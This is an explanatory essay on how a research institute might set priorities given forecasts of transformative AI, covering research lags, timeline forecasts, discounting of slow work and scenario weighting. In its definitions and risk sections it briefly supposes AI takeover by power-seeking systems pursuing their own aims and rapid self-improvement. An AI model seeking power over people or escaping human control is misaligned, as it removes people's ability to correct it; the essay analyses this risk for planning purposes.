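# Setting research priorities when transformative AI may be near

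## How ordinary research planning works and which of its assumptions fail

A research institute sets its priorities by deciding which questions to study, what methods to use and how many years to spend. Most institutes expect the world to be much the same when their results come out as when the work began. Some researchers and funders now doubt this because of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). They think there is a substantial chance that AI systems will surpass human thinking within ten years, that AI will cause a catastrophe, or both. An institute that shares either belief has reason to plan differently, in ways that depend on which belief it holds.

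### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives this rough definition and then a more concrete one. Under the concrete definition, AI is transformative if it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives a change on that scale. It also qualifies if it can perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages. A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, qualifies if it becomes the main driver of the change. Because none of this requires consciousness or the full range of human abilities, the category is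 looser than artificial general intelligence (a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can) or superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds people in nearly every domain).

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change the comparison with the industrial revolution implies. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history, and they shifted much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. *Transformative* could cover AI that outperforms people in many jobs, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious when such an advance would amount to a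 change of that size. This vagueness probably matters less to a research planner than to a historian, since the economics of research could change well before the whole economy does. Funders still use the term. Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that its AI programme would be renamed Navigating Transformative AI.

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI systems reach a stated milestone. Karnofsky gave one point on such a distribution in 2016, when he wrote that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. People may quote different years because they disagree about AI or because they have different milestones in mind.

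An especially important milestone for research is automated AI research, the stage at which AI systems can do AI research and development without human researchers. Takeoff is the period of fast AI progress that may follow, and it may last months or many years. AI takeover is the loss of human control of the world to AI systems that pursue their own aims. Joe Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* examines whether highly intelligent systems would seek such power over people. A takeoff could happen without a takeover, and people also fear other catastrophes from AI, such as humans misusing it to engineer a disease.

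### How long ordinary research takes

Most projects begin with a wait for money. The US National Science Foundation tries to tell applicants within six months whether it has declined their proposal or recommended it for funding. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, a fast-tracked application could be funded as early as six months after the due date, according to *Timelines for Assignment, Review, & Funding*, a guide archived in 2017. Some applicants had to wait until near the end of the fiscal year. The grant then sets the length of the work. NIH's *Research Project (R01)* describes awards of one to five budget periods, each normally a year long. Researchers then have to compete for renewal. Congress required NIH to keep its average research project grant at four years, according to *Explaining the 4-Year Duration of Most Research Project Grants* (2012),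 from NIGMS, one of NIH's institutes.

Training a researcher takes longer than a grant. People who received US doctorates in 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 7.3 years from the start of graduate school, according to *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* from NCSES, the US government's statistics office for science and engineering. In the social sciences the figures were 6.0 and 8.8. The overall median from the start of graduate school was also 7.3 years in 1974, although it rose to 8.7 around 1990 before coming back down. A planner who assumed in 1974 that training would keep taking about as long would have done fine for the next half century.

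Publishing the results adds further delay. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that measured delays in health research. One set of figures in its table covers AIDS trials from 1986 to 1996. The median time was 2.6 years from registration to completion, 1.4 years from completion to the first submission of a paper, and 0.8 years from submission to publication. (The median for the whole process was 5.5 years; medians of stages do not add up exactly.) The researchers' own writing-up therefore caused more delay than the journals did. Another review that Morris and colleagues discuss found that trials with null or negative results took six to eight years to be published, compared with four to five for those with positive results.

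The longest delay is usually between a finding and its use. People in medicine often put it at 17 years, with more confidence than the evidence supports. Morris and colleagues found that few studies of the delay were comparable, because they used different start and end points, and that the average concealed wide variation. *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) re-examines the article from 2000 that most people cite for the figure. That article's own analysis covered nine clinical areas and put the time from a landmark study to 50% clinical use at 15.6 years. The evidence took 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks and another 9.3 to reach practice.

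These lags come from medicine, where safety testing and clinical guidelines slow things down, and mostly from before social media. An institute that writes for ministers or AI companies can reasonably expect to be faster. Urgency can also shorten the lag. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney et al., 2020) asked how 17 years might become 17 months for a vaccine. Still, it would be unusual for an institute's findings to change practice as soon as it publishes them.

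### What planners take for granted

Funders also need some way to choose between projects. Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the best-known attempt to provide one in *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964; first published in 1963). He wanted a scale of values for comparing fields that share little except government support. He asked whether a field was ripe for progress and whether its researchers were good, but gave more weight to what the field would contribute to technology, neighbouring sciences and human welfare. NSF's current criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, are similar. Reviewers can apply all of these criteria without considering when the answer is needed.

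Ordinary research planning assumes that results will be used in a world like today's, which is sensible if the world changes slowly. A five-year study of how law firms train junior staff is useful if firms still have junior staff when it ends. Transformative AI could remove the institutions that the study describes, or the people who would have read it.

They also assume that answering a question will take about as much research labour later as it does now. If a question will take three researcher-years whenever somebody tackles it, waiting gains little and mostly means going without the answer. AI uplift, the increase in research capacity from using AI systems, changes this calculation. If the same question will take a hundredth of the labour in 2031, an institute that spends three researcher-years on it in 2027 needs a reason not to wait.

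Some evidence supports the assumption that a late answer keeps most of its value. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that, with a 17-year lag, the health benefits alone of British research into heart disease were equivalent to earning 9% a year on the money. The return rose to 13% with a 10-year lag and fell to 6% with a 25-year lag. Fifteen years of extra delay roughly halved the return, but the research was still worth having because people go on having heart attacks and a late treatment can still help them. In contrast, an answer about whether to release a dangerous AI system may be worth close to nothing once the developer has released it.

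Finally, planners count on being able to correct mistakes. Morris and colleagues describe how doctors widely gave heart-attack patients preventive lidocaine for 25 years without any evidence that it worked. That was a serious mistake, but medicine could still revise the practice. After an AI takeover, people would by definition no longer be able to revise anything important.

### An example institute

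A hypothetical institute has 20 researchers and a five-year plan that runs from January 2027 to the end of 2031. All its numbers are illustrative. Eight researchers work on long studies, six write policy papers and six are doctoral students. The policy papers take nine months each. The long studies are assumed to take 6.7 years, with half a year to get funding, four years of work, and 2.2 years for writing up and publication, as in the AIDS trials. The students take the median 5.7 years.

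Now suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of an event after which the institute's answers are too late to matter. This number, also invented, implies a 65% chance of the event within ten years. The chance that a piece of work comes out in time is then 0.9 raised to the number of years it takes.

| Work (illustrative) | Years until it is finished or published | Finished or published by | Chance of beating the event |
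|---|---|---|---|
| Policy papers, six researchers | 0.75 | Autumn 2027 | 92% |
| Doctoral training, six students | 5.7 | Autumn 2032 | 55% |
| Long studies, eight researchers | 6.7 | Autumn 2033 | 49% |

Fourteen of the 20 people are doing work that will finish after the plan ends, and about half of that work will come too late. A finding that needed 17 years to reach its users would have a 17% chance of arriving in time. These results depend heavily on the invented figure of 10% a year. At 2% a year, the long studies would have an 87% chance of arriving in time, and the director could carry on largely as before.

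### Why "work faster" is only half the answer

The table covers one of the two premises that people hold about AI and research, the risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is coming and research can help prevent it, answers become more valuable if they arrive beforehand and less valuable if they arrive later, because everything afterwards depends on whether it is prevented. This is an argument for starting now and preferring work that finishes early, but only on questions that bear on the danger.

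The other premise, that AI will come to outthink people, affects planning differently. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on which AI strategy questions can't be postponed, argues that AI uplift will at some point give humanity far more capacity for such research. Strategy research that people add today could then be orders of magnitude less valuable, unless it helps before that point or improves the uplift itself. For concreteness, the essay places the cutoff shortly after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level. Its eyeballed guess is that this is about five years away, with a range from 1.5 to 15. This premise gives an institute a reason to postpone some questions, even important ones, if nobody has to act on the answers before research capacity grows that much.

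One commenter on the essay estimated the strength of this reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems will later do over a hundred times as much work on a question, making today's work on it nearly worthless, and a 50% chance that they will add nothing appreciable. The expected value of working on the question now then falls by about half. If the chance that AI systems will do that much work is 90%, the value falls to about a tenth of what it was. Since the best project in one category can easily be more than twice as good as the best in another, a halving should change some choices but not others. The commenter also doubted that confidence above 90% is often justified, because outsiders might not get access to the best tools, ideas need time to spread before anyone acts on them, and AI systems might become good at engineering well before they become good at philosophy.

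The reply in the essay's defense was that a discount may be the wrong way to think about it. Work on a postponable question is useful mainly in scenarios where AI help doesn't come in time, so an institute should ask how much it could improve those scenarios. That seems right in principle, but it is hard to do when comparing 30 possible projects, and the commenter's discount looks more usable for a rough first ranking.

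Someone can accept either premise without the other. A person might fear that terrorists will use fairly modest AI to make a pathogen, but doubt that AI will ever do good research on its own. That person should work quickly and not count on help from AI. Someone else might expect brilliant and perfectly safe AI, and could reasonably leave most hard questions to it. For people who accept both premises, priorities depend heavily on whether the worst danger comes before or after AI that can do large amounts of research. If the AI comes some years earlier, human researchers mainly need to deal with problems that arise before then and can leave the rest to it. If the danger arrives with the same systems or before them, researchers may be unable to hand over the remaining work. The essay assumes a fairly continuous path, with small transformations before big ones, but grants that superintelligence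 could arrive within its early period if takeoff is very abrupt.

If the director of the example institute considered only speed, she could move all eight people from the long studies to policy papers, and every paper would come out within nine months. One of them might be about the governance of space, which the essay lists among the areas concerned mainly with later stages of the AI transition, so it would almost certainly be premature. She might also have cancelled a long study that recorded how offices work before AI changes them, and no later researcher, human or AI, could go back and collect those records. Haste also lets errors through. Thomson and colleagues point to the pandemic, when evidence moved into practice unusually fast and some people took up ivermectin as a cure without mature evidence that it worked.

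The idea that the best time to do a piece of work depends on the kind of work predates current concern about AI. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gave one reason for waiting, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, so early work may go into the wrong problem. He also gave several reasons for acting early. Changing course is more useful the sooner it happens, as is improving one's own skills or recruiting others. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done in sequence and adding people cannot speed them up. Ord was least certain about this last reason, and noted that examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

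He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. But the expert surveys he had at the time put a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years for that work to produce results. A shorter timeline weakens both parts of his advice. The threat is closer and easier to see, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait, and new recruits have less time to do enough useful work to justify training them. Training the institute's six doctoral students would have been an excellent choice on Ord's dates, but if the decisive years come before the autumn of 2032, the students will have to be useful before they finish their degrees.

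## Making a working forecast of when AI becomes transformative

The example institute's first table used an invented 10% annual chance that its answers would come too late. Its director can replace that number with her own forecast. She decides which event matters to her plan, collects probability distributions for when it will happen, averages them, and records her method. A few days' work is probably enough, because published forecasts have recently shifted more in three months than further refinement would shift her average.

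### Choosing the event

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use very different milestones, and *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists describing them in the same words as a common mistake. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is mainly about the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The same group, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five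 times the cost of human labour.

A research planner mostly cares about when her answers will stop being useful, and Ord chose his definition of transformative AI for that reason. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he described it as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. This definition is narrower than a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. He calls the arrival of such AI the deadline for having an impact.

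One reader of Ord's argument objected that people would dispute for years whether such an event had happened. Ord replied that if the planner instead forecasts a checkable milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs, she then needs a second forecast of how that milestone relates to her deadline, and she can get stuck on how hard the last 1% of jobs will be. Ord seems right about planning, but nobody can score a forecast of a vague event. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes this complaint about the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction is "AGI 2027" with no definition. The investor who writes that report grades his predictions each year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, but he can't grade this one.

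The director can plan around Ord's event and track one or two measurable milestones to check whether her forecast is too early or too late.

### Why one year is not enough

In 2026, Ord advised having broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One reason he gives is that well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow range would mean treating many of them as almost certainly wrong. The other is that many of these people are very uncertain themselves, including those known for predicting early dates.

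Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. Ord uses Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the distribution by US presidential term, which gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would therefore have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

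Ord's distribution is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks "we don't know" is a better summary than any single year, though it conveys less than the full distribution.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Collecting only each expert's median therefore discards about half of the uncertainty.

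*AI 2027* shows how the public can misread a forecast that names a single year. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing, but by publication it was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Many outlets still reported the title as a prediction. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes uneventfully.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts most visibly. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group shortened its timelines a little further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company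 would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expects something far slower. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. These dates all assume agreement before 2100. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% to remove that assumption gives about 20% by 2039 and 40%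 by 2050, so the unconditional median is nearer 2057. (This is approximate, because medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly.) AGI may also arrive some time before the panel agrees that it exists.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
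| Ord, 2026 | AI able to take over the world and doubling the pace of science | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

Two older sources show timelines getting shorter. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their estimates shortened by about 30% between the two surveys, but the combined 80% interval still ran from years to centuries. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that all have shortened their estimates and none is especially reliable.

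Forecasts have moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which follows named forecasters, shows that nearly everyone who updated during 2025 moved to a later date, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the *AI 2027* team judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as in their scenario, and had moved their AGI forecast later, to between 2029 and 2032. Within two months they were moving it earlier. Members of the expert panel also moved in different directions. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 15% of those who answered both times raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by more than one level on a ten-level scale, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

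### The trends behind the forecasts

Many of the forecasters rely on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR put very different models on one graph by combining three sets of tasks, ranging from steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours. The horizon originally doubled about every seven months. Since 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*, it has doubled about every three and a half months, which raises annual growth from about threefold to about tenfold.

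The panel's forecasts of this measure were too cautious. In April 2026 the best model could do tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By 8 May METR had measured 3.1 hours.

There are good reasons not to read a date for transformative AI straight off the graph. METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. Fox pointed this out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* when the longest horizon was 12 hours, and METR now treats readings above 16 hours as unreliable. The horizon also depends heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times longer on software work that is easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objected in 2025 to measuring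 difficulty by how long people take. His objection has more force against claims about AI's general ability than against the claim that something has sped up, because other measures also show a speedup.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024 as it had before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

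The large change in November came from a different kind of evidence. METR spent eleven weeks with the internal data of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports serious caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, the earlier rate may have been unusually low, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

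Lifland and colleagues say that this report influenced them more than anything else. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November. They tried several quick methods, which gave central dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. They haven't yet worked out why the model was wrong. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised only that others were surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same thing. Ignoring the update would be a mistake, but a director should hesitate to rebuild her institute around one partly redacted report and a hastily published forecast.

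A simpler model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 shows how much these forecasts depend on a few guesses. It assumes that u − 1, where u is the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, doubles at a constant rate until u is high enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. With those values, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. But nobody knows how much AI was helping programmers in August 2026, and Kokotajlo thought the true speed-up could be as low as 1.04. In that case, u − 1 starts at 0.04, needs almost nine doublings, and reaches the threshold in the spring of 2030, about two years later.

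Forecasts of what comes after that depend on whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 post for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain an acceleration. As a simplified example, suppose each improvement in AI doubles the speed of research. If each improvement also takes three times as much research as the one before, improvements arrive more and more slowly and the acceleration fades. If each takes only one and a half times as much, they arrive faster and faster. Ord thinks an explosion of this kind is unlikely but credible.

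### How likely a catastrophe is

The director can't infer from any of these dates whether the arrival of transformative AI will go well, and estimates of that risk diverge even more than the dates do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was above 10%. Zvi writes that if AI starts improving itself as fast as the November forecasts imply, it will probably kill everyone. The estimates differ partly because they cover different events, deadlines and conditions, but that can't explain most of the gap between less than 1% and more than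 50%.

The director should keep this number separate from her timeline. Suppose she gives a 33% chance that transformative AI arrives during her five-year plan and a 10% chance that it is catastrophic if it arrives. Then the chance that a catastrophe overtakes her work is only about 3%, but the chance that AI overtakes it in some way is still 33%, because AI that turns out well could also make her answers obsolete.

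### Combining the forecasts

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average the probabilities for each date. The AI Futures Project did something similar in August, when each author weighted three forecasting methods and blended the results. Before averaging, the director has to adjust the forecasts so that they refer to more nearly the same event. Top-Expert-Dominating AI might exist for a while before it transforms anything. Ord compares it to a brilliant new graduate who still lacks experience, and puts the delay before senior-level performance at six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Companies or governments might also slow down. She therefore lowers the midpoint of the 35–65% range from 50% to 40%. The rest of the first row below is her own guess, and she has filled in the gaps in the other two rows.

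| Chance that transformative AI has arrived (illustrative) | End of 2027 | End of 2031 | End of 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, based on Lifland and colleagues | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Middle, based on Ord | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Slow, based on the Forecasting Research Institute | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Average with equal weights | 15% | 33% | 53% |

The averaged forecast reaches 50% around 2037. Averaging the three medians instead would give about 2041, and a director who planned for 2041 would overlook the 15% chance that transformative AI arrives in her first year.

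She might reasonably reject equal weights. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies slightly faster, which favours the first row. But anybody who predicted fast progress will look good after 18 months of it, and accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmarks may not carry over to a much larger and vaguer event. If she gives the fast forecast half the weight and splits the rest, the chance by the end of 2031 rises from 33% to 44%.

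### What late work is worth

She can now work out how much to discount slow projects. Let F(T) be the probability that transformative AI arrives within T years. Suppose a project takes T years to produce results, which are worth V if they come before transformative AI and nothing otherwise. The results come too late with probability F(T), so the project's expected value is V × (1 − F(T)).

Ord applies this to writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for people to act on it. He gives about a 1-in-5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. That loss is small compared with the usual differences in value between projects. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after this correction.

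Shorter timelines change the result a lot. Under the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord read, the same book would keep about half its value. Under the November 2026 forecast, a one-year project starting in January 2027 would keep between 35% and 65% of its value, if Top-Expert-Dominating AI is enough to make it useless.

With the equal-weight average, the example institute's doctoral training, which finishes in autumn 2032, keeps about 65% of its value, and its long studies, which come out a year later, keep about 62%. Under the invented 10% a year, the figures were 55% and 49%. Slow work keeps more of its value under the new forecast, even though the forecast gives a higher chance of transformative AI in 2027, because the risk is concentrated at the start. If 2027 passes without transformative AI, the chance over the following four years is only about 21%, compared with 34% at 10% a year. By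 then she would also have good reason to trust the fast forecast less.

The formula undervalues work that remains useful after the deadline. If such work keeps a share k of its value, the fraction becomes 1 − F(T) × (1 − k). For example, records of how offices worked before AI might keep half their value. A study of this kind that finishes at the end of 2031 would then retain 83% of its expected value instead of 67%. The formula also leaves out leverage, the extra good that work can do in one scenario compared with another.

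### If AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet and to reach its full effect gradually, over decades. They argue that AI methods can improve quickly, but somebody still has to turn them into reliable products, and organisations such as hospitals and banks have to reorganise before those products change much. Factory owners needed decades to benefit from electric power because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would by itself give AI systems power over people, and they think familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes can keep people in control.

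If they are right, k is close to 1 for most research and the discount nearly disappears. Some of what happened in 2025 and 2026 fits their account. Observer describes AI agents that did very well at coding and research but drew little interest from shoppers. Observer also expects institutions to take more than a decade to absorb the AI already in use, even if progress stopped.

The main reply is that AI can speed up AI research before hospitals adopt it. A company can use its own systems to build better ones as soon as they are ready. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic happened this way, although people still directed the work. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article that the AI Futures Project lists under November 2025, the two sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal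 technology if it came soon. Much of their remaining disagreement is therefore about whether it will come soon. The METR report is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor on that question, but it has little bearing on their claim about how slowly the rest of the economy adapts.

They would also choose different research. They want better evidence about how people use AI and where it fails, and policies that make society resilient whichever forecast is right. A five-year study of how law firms train junior staff, which did not look worthwhile on short timelines, would be sensible on their view. Suppose the director gives their view a 25% chance and sets k to 1 if it is true. Work that finishes at the end of 2031 then keeps 75% of its value instead of 67%. She should avoid counting the same doubts twice, since the panel's slow forecast probably reflects some of them already.

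### Writing the forecast down

The record can fit on a page. It needs the definition of the event, the date, the sources and their weights, and the probabilities for a few years that matter to the plan. It should also state whether the forecast assumes that governments and companies will let AI advance as fast as it can. The AI Futures Project left this unclear until August 2026. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for a slowdown, while some authors assumed there would be none.

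A written record also makes it harder to pick a convenient date. Ord worries that a minister who hears "we don't know" will take it as permission to believe whichever credible date suits him. He compares this to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor has to prepare for both, with an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to build them. A research director can be tempted too, by 2050 if she loves long studies or by 2027 if she is raising emergency money. When the AI Futures team chose the inputs to their August forecast, they tried not to look at the dates those inputs would produce, though Lifland admits to one exception. The director can do the same by settling her probabilities before she works out which of her 20 researchers they favour.

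## Deciding which scenarios deserve the most work

The director's averaged forecast gives a 33% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031. The share of her institute's work that should prepare for this scenario depends on both that probability and leverage, which is how much a given unit of work improves the outcome if the scenario comes true. Multiplying the two gives a rough weight. A scenario with a 20% chance and a leverage of 3 gets 0.6, while one with a 50% chance and a leverage of 1 gets 0.5, so the less likely scenario deserves slightly more attention. The weights don't translate directly into staff numbers, because the tenth person working on a scenario usually adds less than the first.

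People who agree about dates can still disagree about leverage, and therefore about what to do.

### Why early scenarios may count for more

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argued for preparing for both early and late arrivals of transformative AI, and suspected that people already working on AI risk were neglecting the late ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, accepted much of this in a comment under the essay but concluded that most people should focus on short timelines. Trevor Levin credits Greenblatt with the arguments in *Timelines to what?*, a post in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, Multiplier, and the forecasts Levin attributes to him match those in the comment to the month.

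Greenblatt argues for focusing on early scenarios partly because they are more neglected. If transformative AI takes longer to arrive, world leaders and many other people will probably be working on the problem, and existing projects will have had time to produce results, so one more researcher will matter less. Early scenarios are also easier to plan for, because we probably know which countries and companies would build the AI, roughly how they would build it, and which politicians would be in charge. Somebody writing safety rules for 2029 can read the companies' current policies, but for 2045 they would have to guess which companies will exist. Greenblatt adds that people tend to think better about problems that are close and concrete.

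He also believes that AI is more dangerous if it comes early, and that most kinds of work do more good where the danger is greater. Forecasters have also rated early arrival as more dangerous. A late 2025 copy of Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) gives a risk of 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s and 16% if it arrives between 2040 and 2059. Forecasters can't earn points for correctly predicting extinction, so I trust the direction of these numbers more than their size.

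Research doesn't always achieve more in more dangerous scenarios. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth lowers it by five percentage points, while cutting a 16% risk by a tenth lowers it by only 1.6. But a tenth may be harder to achieve when events move quickly, and if catastrophe were nearly certain, ordinary research would probably change nothing. Greenblatt acknowledges that this argument depends on one's views about how large the risk is and which kinds of work are best.

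Finally, he expects work aimed at early scenarios to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and thinks the reverse is less true. A team that learns to monitor the AI systems of 2028 will still have its skills in 2035, but a plan for governing the AI of 2045 may not help in 2028. One reader replied that short-timeline work can do harm if the timeline turns out to be long. AI companies have argued that powerful AI is coming soon anyway, so they should be at the frontier to make it safe, and have then advanced the frontier themselves. This is a serious objection to starting an AI company but a much weaker one to writing a policy paper.

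### Where Ord disagrees

Ord accepts more of this case than his essay might suggest. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he agrees that work on early scenarios is more concrete and more neglected, and addresses the period when society is least prepared. He objects to advising everyone to pick only quick projects. The risk that AI arrives first might halve a slow project's expected value, but that matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quick one.

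Ord's essay gives examples of slow projects that did very well. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that large multipliers exist but not how common they are, since most new organisations and fields achieve much less.

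The choice between a fast project and a slow one depends on both the chance that AI arrives early and how much good each project would do. Suppose the fast project does 3 units of good if AI arrives within five years and 1 unit if it arrives later, while the slow project does nothing in the first case and x units in the second. If the chance of an early arrival is 20%, which is Ord's figure for transformative AI, the expected good is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units for the fast project and 0.8x for the slow one, so the slow project is better if x is above 1.75. If the chance is 50%, which is Greenblatt's figure for fully automated AI research, x has to be above 4. A slow project that would do ten times as much good as the fast one if AI arrives later is therefore better on either forecast, but one that would do twice as much is better only on Ord's.

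The result also depends on Greenblatt's claim that early work carries over. If the fast project is worthless when AI comes late, the slow one needs an x of only 0.75 on Ord's forecast and 3 on Greenblatt's. Ord gives reasons to think that less work would carry over than Greenblatt expects. By 2035, a bursting bubble could have put today's leading AI companies out of business, China might make better chips than the West, and high unemployment could have transformed public opinion about AI. Plans that depend on today's companies and politicians would then lose much of their value. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that there is no point in building a European alternative to American AI if transformative AI is two years away, but that it could be the most important project if there are ten years.

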